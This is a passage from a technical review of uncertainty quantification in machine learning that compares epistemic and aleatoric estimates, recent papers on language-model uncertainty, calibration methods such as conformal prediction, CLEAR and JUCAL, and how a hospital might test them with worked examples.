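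An earlier comparison in *MAQA* (2024) fits this pattern. The paper introduced questions that require several answers and compared them with AmbigQA, a set of questions with more than one possible interpretation. Uncertainty scores became much worse at detecting errors when the questions required several answers, but the drop was smaller for the ambiguous questions. The paper attributes the smaller drop to the fact that most of the ambiguous questions still seem to ask for a single answer. Low entropy may therefore mean only that the model did not account for other readings of the question.

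### When accuracy does guarantee an epistemic estimate

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why these methods look good on standard tests. They define epistemic uncertainty as regret under log loss, which is the divergence of the model's distribution of answers, p, from the true one. If a question has exactly one right answer, there is no aleatoric uncertainty, and the epistemic uncertainty is −log of the probability that the model gives that answer. High entropy in p then always indicates high epistemic uncertainty. For instance, if the model gives no answer a probability above 0.25, the epistemic uncertainty is at least −log 0.25, or about 1.39 nats.

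Low entropy is a less certain sign, because a model can be confidently wrong, but this can't happen often if its average loss is low. Suppose a model has an average log loss of 0.1 nats and gives one answer a probability of at least 0.95 on 80% of questions. Each time that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss is at least 3.0 nats. At most about 4% of the confident answers can therefore be wrong, because more errors would by themselves push the average loss above 0.1 nats.

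The argument also applies to ensembles. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so when mutual information is high, that entropy and the epistemic uncertainty must be high too. If the members are also accurate on average, their own entropies are close to zero, so mutual information nearly equals the entropy of the averaged prediction.

This result guarantees that good prediction makes epistemic estimates useful, but only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. Otherwise, two models can both be right every time and still get misleading estimates. For example, one question in Tomov and colleagues' data asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*. Elsa and Anna are both correct, with estimated true probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

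| Model's probability of Elsa | Probability of Anna | Entropy (nats) | Epistemic uncertainty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

Entropy ranks the two models in the wrong order. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of p alone can solve this. For any prediction p over K answers, the true distribution might equal p, making the epistemic uncertainty zero, or it might put all its weight on the answer with the lowest predicted probability, making the epistemic uncertainty at least log K. Ensembles don't solve the problem either, because their members can disagree completely while their average prediction is exactly right, as with the all-or-nothing coin agent.

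To test this, they built two datasets with estimated true distributions, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. They estimated the probabilities by counting how often the facts in each question and answer occur together in text, which gave 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna in the *Frozen* example. They tested methods based on the consistency of answers, on ensembles and on the model's internal activations. All had worked well on questions with one answer, but their performance fell to nearly random on the ambiguous questions.

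The size of that fall depends partly on what counts as the truth. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, and it may still encode that Anna is also a princess. Counting its 0.89 nats as epistemic uncertainty makes sense if the goal is to reproduce how often each answer appears in text, but less sense if the goal is to avoid false statements. The probabilities matter more for the diabetes question, because one drug may suit many more patients than another.

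The current version of the study dates from January 2026, so its experiments do not include models released since then. But its proofs do not depend on the model, so even with a larger model, p alone would not determine how uncertainty splits into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

### Does the split suit conversations?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) go further in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, arguing that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is a poor fit for systems that converse with users. They argue first that researchers' definitions conflict. Some define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models, some as the number of plausible models, and some as distance from the training data. These definitions lead to different answers for cases like the same-side coin.

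Their second reason is that, in a conversation, the same uncertainty can change between aleatoric and epistemic from one message to the next. An underspecified question creates aleatoric uncertainty if the model has to answer at once, but the uncertainty becomes reducible if the model can ask what the user meant. The reverse can happen when a model looks up information to fill an apparent gap in its knowledge and finds that the sources disagree, leaving an ambiguity that further searching may not remove.

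Kirchhof and colleagues instead propose three lines of research: studying uncertainty that comes from missing information or an unclear task, developing follow-up questions to reduce it, and having models express uncertainty in words, for example by explaining which possibilities remain and what information would decide between them. They accept that separate estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty have been useful for more structured tasks such as classification.

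The argument from conversation shows that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is relative, which doesn't make it meaningless. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already treated aleatoric uncertainty as relative to the available inputs, and a user's reply is a new input. In 2026, Sale, Kotelevskii and colleagues defended the split in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*, arguing that it depends on the information available in a given setting. In practice, though, the standard formula can't be used to tell whether a clarification would help.

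### Separating underspecified questions from other noise

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, address this by splitting aleatoric uncertainty in two. Specification uncertainty is how much the lowest possible expected loss would fall, on average, if the user's intent, z, became known. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain.

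For an ensemble with members θ, let q(z, θ) be one member's prediction for one possible intent, q(θ) that member's average over intents, and q the average over everything. With log loss, the total is

$$H(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(q_{z,\theta})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(q_{z,\theta}\,\|\,q_\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(q_\theta\,\|\,q)\big].$$

The three terms are the residual aleatoric, specification and epistemic estimates. The first two add up to the usual aleatoric estimate.

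Suppose that "Who won the race?" could refer to either of two races with equal probability, and that the model assigns probability 1 to Ana having won one and Ben the other. The total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, all of it specification uncertainty, which a follow-up question would remove. If someone instead asks how a fair coin will land, the total is also 0.693 nats, but all of it is residual uncertainty. Under the usual formula, the uncertainty in both cases is entirely aleatoric.

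Questions and answers alone can't determine this new split, because the same distribution of answers may come from an unclear question or from real randomness. The method therefore needs a source of possible intents. In the text experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote five clarifications of each input. If these clarifications vary less than users' actual intents, the method can underestimate specification uncertainty.

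Earlier methods also compared answers across clarifications, but they treated the uncertainty that remained after clarification as epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model if the outcome is random. Someone who relied on the epistemic label would try to improve a model that is already perfect.

They tested their method on two text datasets. In one, they removed the part of a text that the model needed to answer a question. The other was AmbigQA, which has 1,141 ambiguous questions and 830 unambiguous ones. The table shows results for an ensemble that they fine-tuned from a small Gemma model, E4B. The first two columns of results give the AUC for detecting inputs that lacked information, and the last two for detecting wrong answers to inputs that had enough information.

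| Estimate | Passage removed | Ambiguous question | Errors, passages | Errors, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.771 | 0.668 | 0.660 | 0.554 |
| Residual aleatoric | 0.576 | 0.507 | 0.754 | 0.774 |
| Epistemic | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.615 | 0.680 |
| Usual aleatoric, no clarifications | 0.761 | 0.486 | 0.780 | 0.836 |
| Usual epistemic, no clarifications | 0.608 | 0.535 | 0.533 | 0.697 |

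The components carried separate, useful signals. Of the three new terms, the specification estimate was best at detecting missing information and the residual estimate was best at detecting errors. The pattern was similar for a smaller Gemma ensemble and a mixed ensemble of four open models, except in one case, where the specification estimate was slightly better at detecting errors. The pattern also held when the researchers hid parts of images. Only the specification share of the total grew consistently as they covered more of an object.

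The usual aleatoric estimate detected missing passages almost as well as specification uncertainty did. Specification uncertainty helped most with naturally ambiguous questions, where the usual estimate was no better than chance, but its own AUC there was only 0.60 to 0.67 across the three ensembles. The usual aleatoric estimate detected errors better than the residual aleatoric estimate in every comparison on text.

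The error results also reveal a problem with the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic". An unambiguous factual question usually has one right answer, so by Tomov and colleagues' reasoning it has almost no aleatoric uncertainty, and a wrong answer must come from a gap in what the model learned. But the aleatoric estimates detected these errors better than the epistemic estimates. Each ensemble member apparently spreads its probability over several answers when it lacks the right one, and the formula counts that spread as noise. Similarly, in the earlier straight-line example, the model's error appeared in the noise estimate.

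Developers who use these estimates could therefore take the wrong action. Vashurin and colleagues recommend abstaining when residual uncertainty is high, on the grounds that neither clarification nor a better model would reduce it. But a better model or a search would help with many of these factual questions.

Small, open models, including Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Gemma 4 E4B, answered the questions. Gemma 4 is newer than the Gemma 3 model in *Why Don't You Know?*. GPT-5.6 Luna only wrote clarifications and graded answers, so the results do not show how well the method would work for a large model.

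### Estimates from a single model

Training several large language models to form an ensemble is usually too expensive. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier instead estimate both uncertainties from one unmodified model. Their idea is that a prediction is epistemically uncertain if small changes in the model's weights would change it a lot. If g is the gradient of the predicted probability p with respect to the weights, and Σ describes how uncertain the weights are, then

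$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta(p) \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g.$$

Since Σ is unknown, they assume that all weights are equally uncertain and independent. The epistemic estimate then reduces to the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖². The aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. For a whole answer, they average over its tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time).

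The assumption about the weights is crude, but the usual alternative requires the training data, which developers rarely release. Substitute data can distort the result. For DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts by topic, estimating Σ from posts on one subject made the model look too certain about that subject. Rankings of posts by uncertainty were closer to the ranking from all the data under the simple assumption (rank correlation 0.979) than with single-subject estimates (0.920 to 0.962).

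On artificial problems, the epistemic estimates had rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.99 with reference values from Markov chain Monte Carlo. Grünefeld and colleagues then used the method to predict whether language models answered questions correctly. Combining the epistemic and aleatoric estimates gave the highest average AUC on TruthfulQA, whose questions often have a plausible but false answer, though it was only 0.63. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the combination's AUC was close to chance. They conclude that uncertainty in the weights is most informative when a question has several plausible answers.

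That is weak evidence that the epistemic and aleatoric estimates are separate signals. When a standard classifier predicts a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p), and the gradient of p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the model's raw score. The epistemic estimate therefore contains the square of the aleatoric estimate as a factor. A prediction of 0.5 gets an epistemic estimate about 640 times as large as a prediction of 0.99 if the raw score is equally sensitive to the weights in both cases. A confident but wrong prediction will tend to get low estimates of both kinds of uncertainty.

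The method also leaves the overall scale of the epistemic estimate unknown because it sets the uncertainty of every weight to 1. The sizes of the two estimates therefore can't be compared.

### Correct answers are not a test of the split

Most of the language-model results above measure how well an uncertainty estimate predicts whether an answer is correct. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, point out that researchers use correctness because they can't observe how uncertain a model should be. They argue that mainstream methods only measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, and therefore miss errors that the model makes consistently.

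They also show how much the choice of uncertainty score matters. Using Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, they compared three popular scores on a set of science questions and selected the 10% of questions that each score rated most uncertain. Any two of these selections shared only about 15% to 37% of their questions. The scores can't all be right about which questions are the most uncertain, and the model's accuracy can't be used to choose between them because it is the same for all three.

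Their criticism is too strong for questions with one right answer, because Tomov and colleagues' bound limits how often an accurate model can be confidently wrong. But it applies fully to the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose one method attributes 80% of the uncertainty about every answer to noise and another attributes 20%. If their totals are the same, both methods rank the answers identically and detect errors equally well, whether the aleatoric or the epistemic estimate is used.

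Tests that compare the estimates with a known distribution of answers or with the labels of several annotators are more direct, but they don't always check the size of the estimates either. Christensen and colleagues measured the correlation between aleatoric estimates and the annotators' disagreement. Like the UDE, a correlation ignores the scale of the estimates. A hospital could learn from such a test which parts of a scan are the most ambiguous, but not how much of the doubt about an outline comes from ambiguity.

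## Choosing an uncertainty method where errors are costly

The wrong uncertainty score can waste half or all of a specialist's time, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In an invented example, a hospital's model reads 200 scans. Half are blurred, and the other half show conditions that were rare in the training data. The model is wrong on 40% of each group. A specialist has time to review 100 of the scans. She is also wrong on 40% of the blurred scans, because they lack the information she needs, but on only 5% of the unfamiliar ones.

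Without her, there would be 80 errors. Referring an unfamiliar scan to her prevents 0.35 errors on average, and referring a blurred scan prevents none.

| Score used to choose 100 scans | Unfamiliar scans referred | Errors prevented | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct epistemic ranking | 100 | 35 | 45 |
| Total uncertainty, equal for both groups | about 50 | about 17.5 | about 62.5 |
| Inverted epistemic ranking | 0 | 0 | 80 |

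The model's own accuracy is 60% in all three rows, and its calibration and log loss are also the same. The total uncertainty in the second row is correct. The model errs equally often on both groups, so a correct estimate of its chance of error is the same for both, and the hospital in effect refers scans at random.

The best ranking depends on what the hospital can do. Suppose it could retake 100 scans instead of referring them, and retaking a scan cut the model's error rate from 40% to 10% for blurred scans but made no difference for unfamiliar ones. Using the inverted ranking would then prevent 30 errors, while using the correct epistemic ranking would prevent none.

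### The ideal score for each decision

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) sets out which score would be ideal for several common decisions if the true probabilities were known. In the table, A is the true aleatoric uncertainty at an input (the lowest possible expected loss) and E is the model's regret there, so the model's expected loss is A + E.

| Decision | Ideal score |
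|---|---|
| Abstain to limit error of any kind | Total uncertainty, A + E |
| Abstain to limit avoidable error | Regret, E |
| Abstain to limit both | A weighted sum of A and E |
| Detect inputs unlike the training data | Ratio of two input densities |
| Choose the next example to label | Expected reduction in the retrained model's error |

The first rule dates from 1970. The second comes from *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025), where a model's penalty is its regret when it answers and a fixed amount when it abstains. The best policy is then to abstain whenever the expected regret exceeds the fixed penalty.

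Paplhám and colleagues prove that these two rules are the ends of one family. Suppose a hospital sets limits on both the average loss and the average regret of the scans that the model handles alone, and wants it to handle as many as possible. It should let the model handle a scan if

$$(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E \le \tau,$$

where λ lies between 1/2 and 1, and both λ and the threshold τ depend on the limits. At λ = 1/2 this is total uncertainty, and at λ = 1 it is regret alone. λ never falls below 1/2 because regret counts towards both limits and noise only towards the first. If the hospital puts the same price on each unit of loss and each unit of regret, it pays for noise once and for regret twice, so λ is 2/3.

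Regret is the ideal score for referral only if the specialist reads scans as well as anyone could. In general, the hospital should rank scans by the model's chance of error minus the specialist's. If she is weak on some kinds of scan, a hospital that ranks by epistemic uncertainty will send her some that she reads no better than the model does, even if its estimates are perfect.

The density ratio for detecting unfamiliar inputs is how common an input is in the unfamiliar source divided by how common it is in the training source. It doesn't depend on the labels or the model. For example, a new scanner that prints a logo in the corner of each image produces inputs unlike the training data, but the diagnosis may be as easy as before. The ratio also doesn't shrink as training data accumulate, as regret does.

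The ideal score for choosing which inputs to label is how much the model's average error over all future inputs would fall if it trained on the new label. Computing this exactly means retraining the model for every candidate and every possible label, so practitioners approximate it. Regret is a poor approximation because a very rare condition can have high regret even though labelling one example of it may barely change the average error. On seven image datasets, Paplhám and colleagues chose which images to label by the current model's true regret, and the results were close to or worse than those of random choice.

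They also measured how much the ideal scores differ, using a variant of the oscillating curve from Jiménez and colleagues. They fitted a Bayesian model to 50 points, made sure that its model class contained the true curve, and computed five scores exactly (two of them for labelling). They then selected the top 20% of inputs under each score and measured the overlap between two scores as the share of inputs selected by either that were selected by both. The overlap was 26% between the scores for limiting total error and limiting avoidable error, at most 1% between the total-error score and each of the other three, and at most 35% for every other pair.

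The disagreement therefore remains even when every quantity is known. It also matters to buyers, because the ranking of real methods changes with the task too. A method that is best at detecting unfamiliar images may be a poor choice for referral.

### Letting the cost define the uncertainty

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the definition of uncertainty should depend on the decision being made. They measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, calculated using the model's probabilities. This measure is the variance when the task is to estimate a number under squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities under log loss. Two people who use the same model for different decisions may therefore need different measures.

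The difference is large when some errors are much more harmful than others. Suppose that missing a melanoma has a loss of 20, an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 1, and the right action has a loss of 0.

| Probability of melanoma | Expected cost without biopsy | Expected cost with biopsy | Cost of the best action | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 |
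| 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Entropy is highest for the third patient, who clearly needs a biopsy. The decision-based measure is highest for the second patient, for whom the two actions have almost the same expected loss. This measure equals the expected loss that a perfect second opinion would prevent, so a clinic with one appointment to offer should give it to the second patient.

Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise define the reducible part of uncertainty as the expected fall in this loss after new data. That fall depends on the loss function, the learning method and how the data are collected. In principle, letting the amount of new data go to infinity splits uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts. They recommend estimating the effect of a realistic amount instead, because the data available in practice are finite.

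They would replace the aleatoric-epistemic view. The referral example partly supports them, because the hospital could decide which cases to refer without separating the two kinds of uncertainty, by comparing the expected number of errors with and without the specialist. But it would still have to estimate where she does better than the model, and it can't get that from total uncertainty.

A model's estimate of how much new data would reduce its uncertainty can also be poor. In simple problems where exact Bayesian inference was possible, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information could be far from the long-run reduction in predictive entropy. This happens because a model with little data simulates future data badly. Mutual information was a better guide to how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters. They conclude that a model's uncertainty estimates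 alone are not a reliable reason to trust it, and that outside evidence is essential.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, keep the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty but make it depend on the loss. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the averaged prediction if the truth is a random draw from the second-order distribution. The aleatoric part is the loss that would remain if the true distribution were known before the prediction was made, and the epistemic part is the difference. Log loss gives the standard entropy formula. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, gives a different formula.

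The two members of the earlier ensemble give class A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. The entropy formula gives an epistemic estimate of 0.032 nats, but the zero-one version gives 0 because both members choose A. If the second member gave A a probability of 0.3 instead, the averaged prediction would be wrong with probability 0.4. Knowing which member was right would reduce this to 0.2 on average, so the zero-one epistemic estimate would be the difference, 0.2.

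Hofman and colleagues prove that a model allowed to abstain should do so first on the inputs with the highest expected loss. In practice, this means ranking inputs by total uncertainty, computed with the same loss that measures the result. For example, suppose a model gives one photograph two possible diagnoses at 0.5 each, and gives another photograph one diagnosis at 0.55 and nine others at 0.05 each. Entropy is higher for the second photograph (1.68 against 0.69 nats), but the top diagnosis is more likely to be wrong for the first. A clinic that counts wrong diagnoses should therefore refer the first photograph.

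In the experiments, the best version of the formula depended on the task. When random forests predicted types of forest cover, abstention worked best if the two losses matched. When a deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 was used to detect unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, mutual information reached an AUC of 0.860, compared with 0.762 for the zero-one epistemic estimate. The zero-one version did best in active learning, perhaps because it ignores disagreements that leave the predicted class unchanged.

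The result for abstention is proven, but the other two are patterns in particular benchmarks. Hofman and colleagues warn that detection scores depend on which unfamiliar images the researchers pick. All the gains depend on a reasonably faithful second-order distribution, which the usual methods often fail to provide.

### When total uncertainty is enough

If total uncertainty is the right score for abstention, many users may not need to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Data from Paplhám and colleagues support this objection. On CIFAR-10H, the model's true expected loss and its true regret had a rank correlation of 0.99 across the test images. An accurate estimate of total uncertainty would therefore have ranked the images almost exactly as regret did, and separating the two uncertainties would have added almost nothing.

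This agreement depends on how good the model is. On five other image datasets with several labels per image, the median correlation was 0.95 for networks trained on one label per image and 0.76 for networks trained on the full distribution of labels, which predicted the annotators' votes better. The researchers left out three more datasets, on which the regret ranking of methods was unstable. Regret made up 59% of the expected loss for the single-label networks and 37% for the others. As a model improves, more of its remaining loss is noise, and total uncertainty becomes a worse guide to avoidable error.

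The same thing would happen in the hospital. Suppose a new model still errs on 40% of the blurred scans but on only 10% of the unfamiliar ones, raising accuracy from 60% to 75%. A correct estimate of total uncertainty now ranks every blurred scan first, so the specialist reads 100 scans she can't help with and prevents no errors. A correct epistemic ranking would prevent 5. Total uncertainty is therefore useless for referral with the better model, although using it instead of epistemic uncertainty now leads to only 5 additional errors, down from 17.5.

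Total uncertainty is a sensible default if the only choice is whether to accept a prediction and the penalty for abstaining is the same in every case. It can't help a clinic choose between taking a new photograph and consulting a specialist, because two photographs with the same total may need different actions. An epistemic estimate can help with that choice only if it is accurate enough. On two datasets where expected loss and regret ranked the images differently, combining a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates was little better than using one alone. Anyone proposing to replace total uncertainty should therefore have to show that the replacement improves the decision in question.

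### What calibration repairs

Several methods use held-back cases to correct a model's uncertainty estimates after training. Of these, conformal prediction gives the strongest guarantee. In its simplest form for numerical outcomes, an analyst ranks the model's absolute errors on the held-back cases and uses one of the largest as the half-width of every prediction interval. With 100 held-back cases and a target of 90%, she uses the 91st smallest error, because the method multiplies 0.9 by 101 and rounds the result, 90.9, up to 91. If new cases come from the same distribution, their intervals will contain the outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

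Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all cases. If nine tenths of patients are of familiar types and their intervals have 95% coverage, coverage for the rest can be as low as 45% and overall coverage will still be 90%. No method can fully solve this. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025) note in *CLEAR* that a procedure that guaranteed coverage at every input, for any distribution and with finite data, would have to give infinitely wide intervals. Jiménez and colleagues add that conformal prediction doesn't divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, so it complements epistemic estimates but can't replace them.

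CLEAR tries to make coverage more even by giving each kind of uncertainty its own multiplier. Its interval is

$$\hat{f}(x) \pm \big(\gamma_1 \cdot \text{aleatoric}(x) + \gamma_2 \cdot \text{epistemic}(x)\big).$$

The method tries many ratios λ = γ₂/γ₁ (not the λ above) and, for each, finds the smallest γ₁ that gives the required coverage on the held-back cases. It then keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a proper score that penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them.

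In simulations, intervals based only on aleatoric estimates covered too few outcomes where data were sparse. Intervals based only on epistemic estimates were too wide there and slightly too narrow elsewhere. CLEAR, which balances the two uncertainties, stayed near the target coverage throughout. On 17 real datasets, the epistemic-only intervals were on average 17.5% wider than CLEAR's, and the aleatoric-only intervals 28.3% wider. But intervals from a better aleatoric baseline, which models the residuals instead of the outcomes, were only 3% wider than CLEAR's, so much of CLEAR's advantage over the first aleatoric baseline came from modeling the residuals and not from balancing the two uncertainties.

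Azizi and colleagues also used house prices from Ames, Iowa, to test whether the balance between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty responds correctly to the data. The table shows the ratio of the first to the second after calibration.

| Data used | Ratio λ | Epistemic/aleatoric |
|---|---|---|
| 2 features | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| All features | 14.45 | 7.72 |
| All features, half of the training data | 17.97 | 14.09 |
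| All features, a fifth of the training data | 100 | 250.5 |

The ratio moves in the right direction in every row, since removing features adds aleatoric uncertainty and removing data adds epistemic uncertainty. Its size is harder to trust. In the last row λ equals 100, the highest value in the paper's search grid, so the ratio of 250 may partly reflect where the search stopped. CLEAR also selects the combination that gives the best intervals, so if one of its two inputs is poor, it compensates by giving more weight to the other. Users can therefore rely on the interval more than on the ratio.

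Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, apply the same idea to ensembles of classifiers. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the averaged prediction's raw scores by one constant. This makes all predictions more confident or all less so, and can't correct an ensemble that is too sure about unfamiliar inputs and too doubtful about familiar ones. JUCAL uses two constants. If f_m is the vector of raw scores from member m and f̄ is the members' mean, the new scores are

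$$\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}.$$

The constant c₁ adjusts each member's confidence, and c₂ scales the disagreement between members. The method converts the new scores to probabilities, averages them, and chooses the two constants that minimise log loss on held-out cases.

For example, suppose two members give class A log-odds of 1 and 3 (probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95). With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the log-odds become 0 and 4 (probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98). The epistemic estimate rises from 0.050 to 0.180 nats, while the aleatoric estimate barely changes, from 0.387 to 0.392. If both members had given log-odds of 2, nothing would have changed.

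On twelve text-classification datasets (six tasks, each with all or a tenth of the training data), JUCAL lowered the log loss of ensembles of fine-tuned language models by up to 15%. Ensembles of five models corrected with JUCAL usually beat temperature-scaled ensembles of 50. In the JUCAL-corrected ensembles of 50, the two uncertainty estimates also changed sensibly with more data: epistemic estimates were clearly lower with the full training data than with a tenth of it on all six tasks, while aleatoric estimates usually showed no consistent trend. The models were small, with at most 770 million parameters, and the calibration sets were fairly large. Heiss and colleagues call the paper a preliminary version and say that the scale of the two estimates needs more research.

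Neither CLEAR nor JUCAL can detect an error that all members share, because multiplying zero disagreement by any constant still gives zero. Both methods choose their constants using one outcome per input, which tests the combined prediction but not the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They apply the same constants everywhere, so they can correct estimates that are wrong by a common factor but not estimates that are too high for one group and too low for another. If the hospital buys a new scanner, constants chosen on images from the old one may not suit the new one.

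### Testing the candidates

Accuracy comes first because it limits how much the choice of uncertainty method can matter. If the hospital's model erred on 2% of each group of scans, it would make 4 errors in total, so a ranking could prevent at most 4. The hospital should also ask for a low log loss, which limits the average noise and the average regret.

It should then check for bias by comparing predicted and observed frequencies in held-out cases for each scanner, age band and condition, because an ensemble's disagreement doesn't reveal bias. This check is weak for rare conditions because few cases are available. With 100 cases, the margin of error on an observed frequency near one half is about ten percentage points.

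A sample of repeated labels is the most direct test of the noise estimate. If two radiologists independently read 300 scans and disagree on 20% of them, the true disagreement rate is probably within five points of that. The ensemble's predicted disagreement rate is the average of 2q(1 − q) over members and scans, where q is a member's probability for the finding. If that average is 35%, the ensemble's noise estimate probably includes some epistemic uncertainty. This test requires the radiologists to label the same outcome that the model predicts. If the model predicts a biopsy result, their disagreement about the scans is weak evidence about the noise in that result.

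Next, the hospital or its supplier can retrain the model on less data and on partly shuffled labels, using de Jong and colleagues' protocol. If the aleatoric estimate changes with the amount of data, a user can't treat it as a property of the scans. This test requires many training runs, but it can reveal a failure that testing a single trained model would miss.

The hospital should test the method on the kinds of unfamiliar data it expects, such as images from another site or a new scanner, because a method that works for one kind of change may fail for another. These images also need labels. Without them, the hospital can check whether the method detects that the images are different, but not whether it flags the ones the model gets wrong.

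Even a method that passes these tests may miss part of the epistemic uncertainty. For safety-critical uses, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty. A high estimate is then a reason to refer the case or collect data, but a low one does not prove that the remaining uncertainty is noise. Treating estimates as lower bounds suits deep ensembles, which omit bias and most data uncertainty. It needs more care with evidential networks, whose estimates depend on the regulariser, and with some Bayesian methods. Those Bayesian methods give higher estimates when data are scarce, but the same researchers attribute this to a failure to learn the underlying distribution.

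Jiménez and colleagues also advise using several methods that capture different parts of the uncertainty. If one method gives a high estimate of epistemic uncertainty and another doesn't, the case is worth checking more closely. Agreement is weaker evidence, because methods that use the same training set and type of network can have the same bias.

The last comparison should be a trial of the actual decision, using the same predictions for every candidate so that a more accurate model can't make its uncertainty score look better. The hospital would let each score choose 100 of 200 scans for referral and count the errors that referral prevents, with random choice and total uncertainty as baselines. The specialist has to read all 200 scans, because otherwise the hospital can't tell how many errors a different choice would have prevented. A trial of this size could distinguish a method that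 prevents 35 errors from one that prevents 17.5, but it might not distinguish 35 from 28, because chance alone can change such a count by about 5.
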